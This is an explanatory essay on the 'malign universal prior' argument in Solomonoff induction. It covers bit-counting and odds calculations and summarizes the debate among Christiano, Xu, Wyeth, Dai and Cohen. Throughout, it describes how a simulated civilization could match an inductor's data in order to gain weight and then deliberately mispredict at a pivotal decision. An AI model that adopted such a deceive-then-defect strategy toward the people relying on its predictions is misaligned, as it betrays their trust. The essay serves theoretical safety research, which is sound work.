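# How a malign hypothesis in universal induction identifies the data it must match

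## Universal induction and the data a malign hypothesis must reproduce

Universal induction, also known as Solomonoff induction after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is an idealized method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, gives short programs more weight than long ones, drops the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far, and predicts with the rest. The sums involved are uncomputable, so no computer can carry out the method exactly, but theorists study it as a standard for ideal prediction.

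In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that this ideal has a flaw. Some short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes contain civilizations. A civilization that understood its situation could make the program's output match somebody's data for a long time, then deliberately make it wrong at a prediction that matters. People have debated this ever since, and the discussion site LessWrong has a tag page, *Malign Prior Arguments*, with ten posts on variations of the argument. In one of them, *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says they have never been able to make sense of it.

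For this to work, the civilization has to reproduce one particular stream of data, recorded by one sensor in a universe it has no contact with. It is not obvious how it could do that, or whether doing so would use up the advantage the malign program gets from being short.

### Programs, bits and odds

Fix a programming language in which every program is a string of 0s and 1s. (Formally the language is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.) A program of length L bits gets the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin L times. The universal prior gives a string the summed weight of all the programs that output it. When the string is the beginning of a longer record, every program whose output starts that way counts:

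M(x) = sum of 2^−L(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A program with useless bits added to the end does not count a second time. Here x is the data history, or prefix, which is the exact sequence of observations so far. Universal induction predicts the next bit by comparing M(x0) with M(x1), the weights of the two possible continuations. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) uses the history 0101 as an example. The prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011, rescaled to sum to one, give the prediction. This is conditioning, which keeps only the weight of hypotheses that predicted x and renormalizes it.

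Suppose that only two programs output 0101. One is 20 bits long and continues with a 0, and the other is 23 bits long and continues with a 1. Their weights are 2^−20 and 2^−23, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 8/9. Conditioning on 0101 removes every other program but does not change the ratio between these two. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a gap of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1, a gap of 20 bits about a million to one, and a gap of 30 bits about a billion to one.

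Hypotheses can also be probabilistic. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the universal prior as a mixture of such hypotheses. As in Bayes' theorem, the weight of each hypothesis after the data is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to x. A hypothesis that assigned x a probability of one in a thousand therefore loses about 10 bits, as if its program had been 10 bits longer. Nearly every step in the debate over the malign prior involves a trade-off between program length and the probability assigned to the data.

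Program length, and therefore the prior, depends on the programming language. A string's shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, so a universe with a short description in one language may need a long one in another. If a computable process generates the data, the prior's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the right ones as the history grows. This long-run guarantee still allows one badly wrong prediction at a moment somebody picked.

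### The honest hypothesis

In Christiano's example, some people in the year 2020 build a camera for their AI, collect a sequence of bits from it, condition the universal prior on those bits, and use the resulting predictions to make economically significant decisions. The system that does the conditioning and predicting is called the inductor. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a version with more obvious stakes, in which the future bits will record what a person in a sealed room concludes after thinking for a year. A good inductor would therefore provide that conclusion a year early.

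The honest hypothesis is the one we want universal induction to favor. It is a program of length H bits that simulates the true physics and reads the data off the real sensor.

H is large even if physics is simple. Xu considers a program that predicts what a certain person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from the beginning of time. The program that simulates the universe may well be the shortest, since the universe probably had simpler initial conditions than the Earth did, and the prior does not penalize running time. But that program must also locate the person's typing within the simulated universe, and Xu expects the instruction for doing so to be very complicated.

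The camera raises the same difficulty. The laws of physics contain no description of a camera, so the program has to locate the Earth, follow a small device through space, start reading at the right time, and specify which of the device's physical states count as 1 and which as 0. Picking one place out of a trillion equally describable ones takes about 40 bits, and a universe has far more places than that.

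Wei Dai, a participant in these discussions, wrote the total as a sum of three parts in a comment that Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*:

H = K(physics) + K(starting conditions, given the physics) + K(pointer, given the rest)

K is the length of the shortest description, and the pointer is the part that specifies where to look. Dai assumed a deterministic universe that does not branch. If the physics included chance events, the honest hypothesis would give x a probability below 1 and would lose weight for that as well.

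H has no agreed value. Christiano judged that it is much smaller than existing compression software could achieve on the data, but large enough that a quite different kind of program might be shorter.

### Christiano's argument

A different kind of program simulates a simple, lawful universe for a very long time. Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could probably implement universes rich enough for life. If life appears and the universe is hospitable, life spreads, and agents with goals eventually control most of the universe. These agents arise from the simulation, so the program doesn't have to describe them and they add nothing to its length.

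Given enough time, such a civilization may come to understand its physics and starting conditions completely. It then notices that its universe has a very short description in some formal language. Anyone who uses a universal prior based on that language therefore gives weight to programs whose output depends on what the civilization does.

Xu illustrates this from our own side. Somewhere in the prior is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. By moving iron about, humanity could write whatever it liked into that program's output. The program is long and has next to no weight, but the inhabitants of a universe can look for shorter ones. The rule by which a program turns part of a simulated universe into output bits is its output channel. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells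 that all update by one fixed rule, a run might start with a single live cell, and reading that same cell at regular intervals would make a very short output channel. On Christiano's account the civilization lists the simplest channels and takes control of those it can, many at once if that is cheap. (Critics dispute whether it could know enough about its channels to do so.)

An agent might try to influence the prior's predictions because people in another universe may act on them. Xu points out that if those people use the prior to decide which program to write and run next, an agent that controls the answer might get its values, or even itself, built into their universe.

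A program needs weight to influence predictions, and conditioning removes every program that mispredicts. So the civilization has to predict accurately until it reaches the decision it cares about. The point where it then changes its output is the deviation. Christiano supposed that some civilizations would predict honestly forever, but that most would have some agenda and would at some point use their accumulated weight to pursue it.

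None of this has to be likely. If one civilization in a thousand carries out the plan, that improbability adds only about 10 bits to the malign hypothesis's description length. Christiano concluded that such civilizations probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it to make an important decision.

A malign hypothesis is a program that simulates another universe whose inhabitants produce x in order to influence a later prediction. Let L be the number of bits needed to specify the universe and how to read output from it. Christiano thought it plausible that the civilizations hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, counting only programs that do something interesting. These fractions correspond to about 20 and 30 bits. Xu estimated L for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. He allowed about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern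 and 2 for the reading procedure, and rounded the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He considered anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

These numbers are rough. The 8-byte figure rests on a guess that an eight-by-eight block of cells can grow into intelligent life, which nobody has shown, and Xu admits to not being an expert. The two estimates also measure slightly different things, and the gap of about 100 bits between them corresponds to a factor of about 2^100 in odds. The argument depends on the weaker claim that L is much smaller than H. The malign hypothesis has a head start of H − L bits.

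### A written string or a simulated copy

The term "malign hypothesis" is used for two rather different programs, which are easy to confuse. Xu's post opens with one but is mostly about the other.

In the written-string form, the civilization chooses a string and writes it somewhere easy to read, such as the cell in the Game of Life. The program simulates the universe and reads the string from that place. It contains no description of a camera or of the Earth. Everything in the output that is specific to x comes from what the civilization chose to write.

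In the simulated-copy form, the civilization simulates the target's universe, including its cameras, and the program reads the simulated sensor, so nobody has to write a message. Xu introduces this idea with a joke programming language in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to call a command that runs ordinary Python, because the command and the Python code together are shorter than a program written directly in the language. In the same way, the shortest program for our data might work by simulating a simpler universe that contains a simulation of ours.

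Wyeth discusses the argument mostly in this form. He gives the name Predictoria to the universe where someone is using the prior, and Adversaria to the one that runs simulations of it and intervenes in them around important decisions. Dai's accounting, which for simplicity gives both universes the same physics, has three parts again:

K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given the physics) + K(pointer to the simulation, given the rest)

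If the copy is faithful, it now produces the right data without anyone composing them. But the program has to point at one sensor in one simulation, and that pointer looks much like the part of H that takes many bits to specify. Wyeth at first rejected the whole argument because Adversaria's pointer has to specify the planet too. He has since partly changed his mind, and now thinks it is unclear whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet does.

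### One string among very many

The difficulty Wyeth ran into affects both forms. There are 2^n possible histories of n bits, so even a million bits, only a moment of video, allows 2^1,000,000 histories. A program that uses no randomness produces a single output, and there are fewer than 2^129 programs of 128 bits or less, so together they can match fewer than 2^129 histories. Xu's 16 bytes (128 bits) describe a universe with a civilization in it and a place to read from, but not x. Xu roughly guesses that by the time an inductor faces an important decision, its observations hold at least a megabyte of information about which inductor it is and what it is deciding.

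The honest hypothesis also has to single out x, and the pointer it uses to do so is what makes H so long. The malign hypothesis looks shorter because L leaves out the pointer or, in the simulated-copy form, because of the hope that a civilization can specify the pointer in fewer bits. But the malign hypothesis must still pick out this history from all the others. That may require a longer program, or the civilization's choice may have a low probability of falling on x. Either one reduces the malign hypothesis's advantage of H − L bits.

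Defenders of the argument have two answers. One is that the civilization works out the history by simulating the target universe from its physics, finding the inductor in the simulation, and copying the data the inductor receives. The other is that civilizations guess the history, either by trying many candidate strings or by choosing among them at random, and the inductor's own conditioning then removes every candidate that mispredicts. In that case, the odds for the malign hypothesis are 2^(H−L) times the share of attempts aimed at x and the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The two answers can be combined. Christiano later sketched a civilization that spends billions of years simulating other worlds to learn which inductors exist and what data they receive, then draws its targets at random from that list, favouring the ones whose predictions it most wants to corrupt.

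## Leaving the data unspecified and letting conditioning select the match

A commenter on *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior*, a 2018 post by Vlad Mikulik, objected that a malign hypothesis has to output x, so its program seems to need x or enough information to work it out. Two strings can both begin with x, with one continuing with what the sensor will really record and the other with what an attacker wants the inductor to predict. According to the commenter, a program for the attacker's string needs an agent that can plan the deception. It also needs x, because the agent has to know what to imitate, and x should take about as many bits to describe as the true string does. The malign program would then contain everything in the honest program plus an agent, so it could never be shorter.

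Christiano replied that the agent adds little to the program's length, because it arises from the simulation, and that the honest program also has to describe a universe that can support life. The commenter agreed that this removes a lot of the overhead. Christiano also said that the program doesn't contain x. Instead, an agent that arises in the universe picks at random from the strings it wants to influence. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the agent saves about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion. The commenter replied that they didn't understand this part.

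A civilization that picks a string at random will nearly always pick the wrong one. The inductor keeps only the hypotheses that happened to predict x correctly, but the wrong picks still carry a penalty, which is easy to calculate.

### The odds after conditioning

A program with fixed bits has only one output, so something has to supply the randomness. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a long reply to Christiano, Michael Cohen uses a version of the universal prior in which each Turing machine reads coin flips from an input tape, making it a probabilistic hypothesis. (Cohen gives the machines with n internal states a combined weight of 6/(π²n²), divided equally among them.) If the coin flips affect a simulated world, they also affect what its inhabitants do, so the civilization picks different targets in different runs.

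The version with programs works the same way. The first L bits describe the universe and the output channel, and any further bits act as the coin flips. All continuations of the program share the weight 2^−L. A civilization can also spread its attempts without random bits, by writing different strings into different output channels. Each target then gets a share of the channels' total weight.

Let q(x) be the probability that the string the civilization chooses begins with x. Let c be the success factor, which is the probability that a civilization of this kind makes the attempt at all and gets its chosen string into the program's output. The weight that the malign hypothesis puts on x is

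2^−L × c × q(x)

The honest hypothesis has no civilization to worry about. Its weight on x is

2^−H × p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the true physics produces x. If the physics is deterministic, p(x) is 1. After the inductor conditions on x, the odds of malign to honest are the ratio of the two weights:

odds = 2^(H−L) × c × q(x) / p(x)

Chance events in the true physics don't put the civilization at a disadvantage to the honest hypothesis. Suppose x includes the results of 1,000 quantum coin flips. A civilization in another universe could not learn these results, however much it studied. But the honest hypothesis can't predict them either, so it gives the actual results a probability of 2^−1000. The civilization can match that probability by flipping its own coins when it composes the string.

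More generally, suppose the civilization aims a fraction a of its attempts at our inductor, and in each of these attempts it reproduces the chance events at their true frequencies. An attempt counts as aimed at our inductor even if the coins then come out differently. The probability of choosing a string that begins with x is then at least a × p(x). It could be a little higher, because an attempt aimed at some other inductor might produce x by accident. The factor p(x) cancels, which leaves

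odds ≥ 2^(H−L) × c × a

The number a is the aim share. After taking logarithms to express the result in bits, the malign hypothesis starts with a lead of H − L, then loses log₂(1/c) because most civilizations don't succeed and log₂(1/a) because most attempts are aimed elsewhere. Noise in the data doesn't reduce the lead further, since both hypotheses lose the same number of bits to it.

The aim share can be extremely small. A program that ignores physics and outputs coin flips is very short, and for any history, some of its runs match, so conditioning never eliminates it. But it gives each history of n bits a probability of only 2^−n. On a million bits of video, that is a penalty of a million bits, and any program that captures some of the video's structure will outweigh it. A civilization that chose among all possible strings would give the same probabilities as the coin-flipping program,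 but would require a longer program. The attack can only work if the civilization chooses from a list far shorter than the list of all strings.

### A worked example

In an example with unrealistically small numbers, the honest hypothesis is H = 10 bits long and the malign one is L = 4 bits long. The physics is deterministic, and half of the civilizations make the attempt and succeed in outputting their string, so c = 1/2.

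The honest hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, all of it on x. The malign hypothesis has a weight of 1/16, which the success factor reduces to 1/32, and this is divided among its targets. If x is the only target, the malign hypothesis leads by 32 to 1. With eight equally likely targets it leads by 4 to 1, and with sixty-four the honest hypothesis leads by 2 to 1.

| Equally likely targets | Malign weight on x | Honest weight on x | Malign-to-honest odds | Probability of the malign hypothesis |
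|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 | 1/2,048 | 1/1,024 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

(The last column assumes that these are the only two hypotheses.)

In the row with eight targets, the malign hypothesis assigns 7/256 of weight to the histories of the other seven inductors. When our inductor conditions on x, that weight is eliminated, and none of it moves to x. Renormalizing scales the malign and honest weights equally, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

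Every malign run left after conditioning matches x perfectly, however many targets there are, because the inductor has thrown out all the runs that don't match. The match doesn't show how much weight the remaining runs have.

The break-even point in the example is thirty-two targets. In general it is c × 2^(H−L) equally likely targets, which doubles with each extra bit of head start. With a head start of 100 bits and a success factor of one in a billion, a civilization could divide its attempts among about 2^70 inductors (roughly 10^21) and still tie with the honest hypothesis at each one. The formula gives only the break-even point, not the actual number of targets, which could be larger or smaller.

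### Naming the target or sampling it

Suppose the program contains a number that determines which target the civilization imitates, instead of leaving the choice to chance. With eight targets the number takes 3 bits, so the program grows from 4 bits to 7, and every attempt now goes to the right target. The weight on x is 2^−7 × 1/2 = 1/256, the same as before. With sixty-four targets the number takes 6 bits, so the program is 10 bits long, the same length as the honest one. The success factor of 1/2 gives it half the honest program's weight, also as before.

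This holds for unequal shares too. An efficient code gives short names to common items and long names to rare ones, so a target that would have received half of the attempts gets a name of 1 bit, and a target that would have received one attempt in 1,024 gets a name of 10 bits. A name of log₂(1/a) bits multiplies the program's weight by a. Choosing at random also multiplies the weight on x by a. (Names have a whole number of bits, so rounding can cost up to one more.)

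The two descriptions also cover the same programs. A program that reads 3 coin flips to pick one of eight targets is a family of eight longer programs, each with a different target written into it. One can count the family as a single hypothesis with a 1 in 8 chance of matching x, or count only the member that matches, which is 3 bits longer.

Both descriptions appeared in replies to Mikulik's post. In Christiano's reply, the agent samples. In another, a malicious program searches every universe, narrows the options to the few prefixes that people use to make pivotal decisions, and specifies one of them. Specifying one takes few bits because few prefixes are left.

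So the commenter was right that the malign hypothesis needs bits to specify its target, but overestimated how many. The name only has to distinguish x from the other entries on the civilization's list, not from every possible string, and it doesn't have to distinguish our camera from every other object in the universe. The civilization itself works out the full history from the name, which adds no bits to the hypothesis.

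This doesn't let anyone describe x in fewer bits than its shortest description. The universe, the output channel, the luck needed for success and the name of the target together form a complete description of x. If they total fewer than H bits, the honest program was never the shortest description of x, although the commenter assumed it was.

### Whether many copies add weight

In the examples so far, the malign side makes one attempt per target. A civilization with a universe's resources could make many more. In the 2025 exchange with Wyeth, Wei Dai argued that this decides the question in the civilization's favour.

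According to Dai, the program for the real Predictoria and the program for a copy of it in Adversaria have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions and pointers. Dai supposed that Adversaria has colonized its universe and runs a trillion reconstructions of Predictoria in parallel, with hidden nanobots that can change crucial events. In this scenario, Adversaria restarts its simulations after each intervention to keep up with new data. Neither the civilization nor its technology adds to the program's length. Dai concluded that each copy has about the same weight as the real planet, and that together the copies far outweigh it. Some civilizations would not run such simulations, but Dai expected the number of copies to more than make up for that.

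In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a commenter imagined a civilization that runs trillions of simulations of a person and rewards the simulated copies for doing what it wants. The commenter argued that if 99.9% of a person's copies are in such a simulation, it is rational to obey. Wyeth disagreed, answering that running a trillion simulations certainly doesn't give the civilization a trillion times the prior probability it would have had with one.

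A program has one output, so it has to read from one copy of the simulation and needs a pointer to that copy. If Adversaria runs a single simulation, a program can locate it with a rule that finds simulations. If it runs a trillion, the same rule finds all of them, and the program needs about 40 more bits to pick one. A trillion programs then replace the original one, each with a trillionth of its weight, so the total weight stays the same.

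Some copies have simple addresses, such as the first or the millionth, and take fewer than 40 bits to pick out. Others then have to take more because, by the Kraft inequality, the weights of all the addresses add up to at most 1 if a program can detect where each address ends. All the programs that begin with a given description of Adversaria therefore share the weight of that description, and more copies can't raise the total above it.

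Copies can still help in another way, which is probably the best case for Dai. Suppose the shortest pointer just gives the coordinates of a place instead of searching for simulations. If the real universe has 2^100 places and our planet occupies one of them, its pointer takes 100 bits. In an Adversaria of the same size, a trillion copies occupy about 2^40 places, so random coordinates hit one of them with probability 2^−60. The trillion copies gain 40 bits over a single copy because they fill a larger fraction of the places a pointer could specify. Adding copies stops helping once they fill the whole universe or a short rule can find them.

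In a comment in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano also compared the fraction of the civilization's universe that goes to manipulating the prior with the fraction of the inductor's universe that goes to cameras. He tentatively concluded that the civilization would have an overwhelming advantage if its fraction were larger and its effort also took up much more of its history.

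Dai's example also avoids the problem of aiming, because all trillion simulations are of the same planet. Suppose instead that Adversaria simulates eight planets, including ours, once each. A program that picks one of these simulations at random picks ours with probability 1/8, and the probability is the same if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of each planet. Adversaria could raise this probability by dropping some of the other planets. This is why the formula includes the share of attempts but not the number of attempts.

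For the same reason, additional copies compensate for civilizations that never try only if those copies fill more of the places a pointer could pick. Because Dai gave both universes the same physics, the malign side in this example gets no advantage from simpler laws, so any advantage must come from a shorter pointer or simpler initial conditions. Wyeth does allow one way Adversaria's pointer could be shorter, since Adversaria would only bother to imitate decision makers.

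### Why the civilization needs no feedback

A civilization that works this way never finds out whether its string matched anything. Christiano illustrated this in a comment on Cohen's post with a story told from the inhabitants' point of view. Once they have chosen their targets, they write strings into every channel they can easily control. They might run extreme high-energy experiments that push the underlying machine into a state where it outputs a bit, or build enormous structures for some output rule to detect. They continue indefinitely without any feedback.

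The civilization doesn't need to specify the data, because the inductor compares the civilization's string with the observed data x. If the civilization aimed at a different inductor, or misunderstood its output channel, the string fails to match x and conditioning removes it, without the civilization having to notice or correct the mistake.

This also applies to mistakes about how the output works. Cohen pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation there is an equally likely one that writes a 0, and argued that the inhabitants therefore can't know what effect they are having. Christiano replied with an example in which the inhabitants know x and want the inductor to predict a 1 after it. They send out x followed by a 1 as a series of high-energy photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the machine maps the frequencies to bits the other way round, every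 bit of the output is flipped, so it fails to match x at the first bit and never produces x followed by a 0. The possibility of this mistake halves the weight of the attempt, a loss of 1 bit, and Christiano noted that the honest hypothesis takes the same loss.

Cohen thought that the inhabitants' own existence would give them one piece of feedback. In his setup, they live on the machine's work tapes, where it does its calculations, and the output tape is write-only, so nothing on it can affect them. But if they believe that somebody is running many machines on random input to make predictions, they can infer that their own machine's output has matched the data so far, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to keep running it.

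If Cohen is right, the inhabitants would conclude that their world is already producing the right output, by a process they don't understand, and that it is safest to leave it alone. The first wrong bit would end the simulation, and them with it. Cohen expected far more support for a faction that wanted to keep the world running than for one that wanted to end it for a slim chance of influencing another universe.

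Christiano rejected this on two grounds. First, he was describing the real universal prior, and nobody runs all the machines in it. An inductor that uses the prior reasons about what those machines would do. The civilization is imagined rather than simulated, so no simulation stops when the output goes wrong, and the inhabitants can't learn anything from the simulation's continuing. Second, he said that the output channels that matter haven't produced anything yet. An honest program doesn't start reading from the camera until somebody has built it, and a malign program can likewise wait until the civilization is ready. He thought worlds where a channel had been running all along and happened to match somebody's data were much less likely.

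Christiano seems right about the inference. Even if someone were running the machines, a channel that hasn't output anything can't have matched or failed to match, so the inhabitants could learn nothing about it from their survival. Cohen's better point is that most simple machines that produce civilizations would probably start writing output long before the civilizations appear. To wait for them, a machine would need a cumbersome description of how to recognize that they have arrived.

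Commenters under Mikulik's post had already discussed this. One worried that a start time late enough for a civilization to have thought everything through would take a huge number of bits to specify, but then suggested that the program could watch one location and start reading when a short trigger sequence appears there. If the sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, the inhabitants can take as long as they like and write it when they are ready. According to another reply, the honest program has to specify a start time too. Waiting therefore does take bits, but the malign hypothesis is only at a disadvantage by the number of bits its trigger takes beyond those for the honest program's start time.

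If the civilization is only imagined, though, it is less clear why it would carry out the plan. Its actions at best correlate with the inductor's predictions, rather than causing them in the ordinary sense, because the inductor is reasoning about what such a civilization would do. Christiano acknowledged that he hadn't dealt with this. If few agents consider that kind of correlation a good enough reason to act, the success factor c is small, and if none do, the argument fails. He thought the argument was most robust if the inductor simulates the early behaviour of civilizations to check whether they commit to the plan, since they would then have an ordinary causal reason to commit.

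### Guessing and spreading the attempts

Cohen had a more general objection to plans that rely on guessing. If an agent can't find out some fact and knows only how likely each possibility is, then however intelligent it is, the logarithm of the probability that it acts on the truth can't average more than minus the entropy of the distribution. For eight equally likely possibilities, that means a loss of 3 bits. Cohen applied this to the output channel of a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might be to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits, and he argued that nothing the inhabitants can observe would help them narrow the possibilities down.

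Christiano accepted the inequality but didn't see how it contradicted the story. The inhabitants' guess about the channel can be very unlikely to be right and still be more likely than the rule that reads one particular camera on Earth. None of Cohen's 3^80 rules would read a camera, because a machine needs many more states to find one and extract its data. In Christiano's made-up example, one output rule in 2^1000 reads a given camera, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The civilization would then have a 400-bit advantage. It can also control many channels at once, so it doesn't have to rely on one guess.

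The same limit applies to the choice of target. If a civilization can't tell which of eight inductors is ours, it loses at least 3 bits on average across the eight. This loss is the log₂(1/a) term in the odds formula, and intelligence can reduce it only by shortening the list of candidates or weighting them more accurately.

Cohen doubted that sensible agents would guess like this. An agent choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and a 50% chance of a reward of 1 wouldn't flip a coin and then act as if the gamble were sure to succeed. He thought Christiano's civilizations did something like this at every step, and that a program would need extra bits to make them do it. A related objection in the same exchange was that acting at random reduces the expected sacrifice and the expected benefit by the same factor. Somebody who won't pay $100 for shoes can buy them with a probability of 1%, spending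 $1 on average, but they get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

Christiano answered that a hypothesis's influence over a prediction isn't proportional to its weight. If the malign hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, it gets 99.9% of the probability after conditioning. If the civilization acts only half the time, it halves its effort and the ratio falls to 500, but the malign hypothesis still gets 99.8%. Acting in only 1% of cases would reduce its weight by about 7 bits. On this view, anyone who thinks the honest hypothesis wins even though the civilizations are X bits simpler must believe that they would make the attempt in less than a fraction 2^−X of worlds. He allowed that this argument could fail if many other civilizations were competing for the same prediction.

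His argument was about whether to act, but the same arithmetic gives a civilization a reason to spread its attempts over many targets. With a 1,000 to 1 lead at a single target, it controls one decision with 99.9% probability. If it divides the same effort among ten similar targets, it leads by 100 to 1 at each and controls each of the ten decisions with 99% probability. That is a much better result, and it doesn't require anybody to act on a belief they don't hold. But a civilization can choose too many targets. With 10,000, the odds at each one fall to 1 to 10, and the honest hypothesis gets about 91% of the probability at each.

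## Working out the data from the physics of the target universe

A civilization that picks its targets at random still needs a list to pick from, and each entry must be the exact sequence of bits that some inductor receives. The civilization can't observe other universes, but if their physics is computable, it can calculate what happens in them. A long enough calculation would then produce x along with everything else in our universe.

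### The search

In its simplest form, the calculation goes through all programs in order of length and treats each one as the laws and starting conditions of a possible universe. Many programs never stop, so the civilization can't wait for one to finish before starting the next. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for another step, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Meanwhile, it searches the simulated universes for people who have built an inductor and copies the bits that go into it. This also gives it the format of the data, such as the order in which a camera records its pixels.

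Christiano told Cohen about a similar method in 2021. His civilization uses rejection sampling: it samples universes, discards those with no important inductor, and keeps the inputs of the inductors that remain. He thought doing this literally would most likely take too much computation, so the civilization would have to treat it as a huge scientific project instead.

Brute-force search is slow. If the laws and starting conditions of our universe take 500 bits to describe, there are 2^500 programs of that length, or about 10^150, and a civilization with no better method has to try them all. But the universal prior ignores running time, and the search doesn't lengthen the L-bit malign program, because the inhabitants do the searching. An infinite Game of Life grid has enough space and time for any finite search, although nobody knows whether a civilization could last that long.

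The search reduces the civilization's lead in bits, because the civilization must divide its attempts among everything on the list. There are infinitely many possible universes, so it can't give each an equal share. Suppose it gives a universe with a K-bit description a share of 2^−K, and divides that share equally among the universe's inductors. (The following calculation isn't from the debate, and only applies the odds formula to this way of choosing.) Let H be 1,000 bits, of which 400 describe our universe and 600 locate the camera. Let L be 200 bits, and let our universe contain about a million inductors, so that picking one takes 20 bits. The civilization starts with a lead of 800 bits and loses 420 because it aims most of its attempts elsewhere, so it still leads by 380 bits before the success factor is included.

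Both hypotheses need 400 bits to specify our universe, so those bits cancel. The honest program then needs 600 bits for its pointer, while the malign hypothesis needs 220 bits to specify the civilization's own universe and choose among a million inductors. Wyeth reached nearly the same comparison for the simulated-copy form. A civilization that favours the inductors with the most at stake can get below 220 bits.

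### Recognizing an inductor and reading a hard drive

Cohen doubted that the civilization could avoid using bits on the pointer. He argued that its strings matter only to the extent that they match one camera on Earth, so the civilization has to specify that camera too. The same large number of bits then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, except for any reduction either side gets by considering only important data.

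Christiano replied that the civilization looks at the simulated Earth, finds the inductors whose predictions are important, and copies their inputs. The civilization only has to look at the simulation and figure out what is going on. This has little to do with how many extra states a Turing machine would need to read a particular location on a particular hard drive. He thought the relevant penalty was the logarithm of the number of predictions the civilization wants to influence, which he expected to be rather small.

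He also gave the example of our physics turning out to be the Game of Life. A dataset on Earth would then be a random-looking configuration of cells. To output it, a program would have to extract the magnetization of a piece of a hard drive while the drive travels through space at high speed. A simple rule that outputs a bit whenever a cell has three live neighbours would be far from sufficient.

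An honest program has to contain all of this as instructions. The civilization faces the same problem, but its scientists solve it inside the simulation, which adds nothing to the program's length. They can recognize an inductor by what it does, wherever it is. Once they have found every inductor, the only thing left to specify is which one to imitate. They then write its data somewhere much easier to read than a hard drive.

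Christiano seems right that these are different penalties, but the length of the civilization's list is much less certain. Neither of them tried to estimate how many inductors there are, and the million in the example above is made up.

### When the physics involves chance

If chance plays a part in our physics, running the physics gives a different history each time, and the civilization learns only how probable each history is. This puts it at no disadvantage to the honest hypothesis as long as it reproduces the chance events at their true frequencies. To do this, it needs a source of randomness and the frequencies themselves, which are part of the physics it is simulating, so it has them as soon as it tries the right program. Using the wrong frequencies would put it at a large disadvantage. If an event happens 90% of the time and the civilization treats it as a fair coin flip, it loses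 on average about half a bit more per event than the honest hypothesis, or about 530 bits over 1,000 such events.

The coin is harder to get because, in a deterministic universe, the starting conditions determine every toss. The program could get around this by feeding its remaining bits into the simulated universe, for example by setting one cell of the grid to the next bit at regular intervals. Describing this rule takes a few more bits, but it gives the inhabitants a cell that behaves like a fair coin. Without such a cell, the civilization has to write many versions of the history, with different outcomes, in places that different output channels read.

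Suppose that x contains the results of three fair quantum coin flips, so there are eight possible versions. The table compares four things the civilization could do. (These figures aren't from the debate either. They follow from the rule that it takes log₂ N bits to pick one of N equally simple places.)

| What the civilization does | Chance that x is among its strings | Share of its weight on x if so | Average share on x |
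|---|---|---|---|
| Flips three coins of its own | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Writes all eight versions | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Writes two versions | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Writes one version | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 |

The average is always 1/8, which is also the probability that the honest hypothesis gives to the three results. But with a long record, the average is a poor guide to what will normally happen. If x contains 1,000 coin flips and the civilization writes a single version, it has a huge advantage in one case out of 2^1000 and no weight in the others. To have some weight in every case, it needs all 2^1000 versions, or about 10^301, each in a place that some program reads. An infinite universe has room for them. In a finite deterministic universe with no random input, a civilization can match a noisy record only by luck, however short its program is.

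Chance also affects whether an Earth with an inductor exists. The honest hypothesis loses weight to all the histories in which no such Earth appears. A civilization that discards those histories before choosing a target avoids some of this loss.

### Simulated histories in a quantum multiverse

A LessWrong commenter, dxu, thought chance was a much bigger problem for simulators. The discussion was about an AI that has to judge whether it is in a simulation. The discussion assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world splits into branches with different weights.

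dxu was responding to an argument that the uncertainty cancels. The simulators don't know which AI will arise, so they spread their simulations over a distribution with N bits of uncertainty. But the AI also has N bits of uncertainty about what kind of world could come out of a real big bang, so it has to multiply the probability of being in a real branch by 2^−N. Since both sides have this factor, the simulation hypothesis wins as long as the simulators use more planets.

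dxu replied that this looks straightforwardly wrong for a Solomonoff inductor. One kind of program computes the quantum multiverse and samples the AI's observations from a branch. Another computes the same multiverse, samples a branch with a spacefaring civilization, locates one particular simulation there, and samples from that. The second kind is longer because it adds a step to the same starting code. There are many programs of the second kind, but most sample from much later times, when there are exponentially more branches, and few of those branches contain a civilization that runs exactly the right simulation.

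This is a good argument against simulators who live in our own universe, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's, who live in a simpler one. The code for their universe is shorter, which gives them their advantage. Even within one universe, the extra step doesn't have to make the program longer. The first kind of program still needs a pointer to the AI's sensor, and a program that reads a string the civilization wrote somewhere conspicuous might need a shorter pointer.

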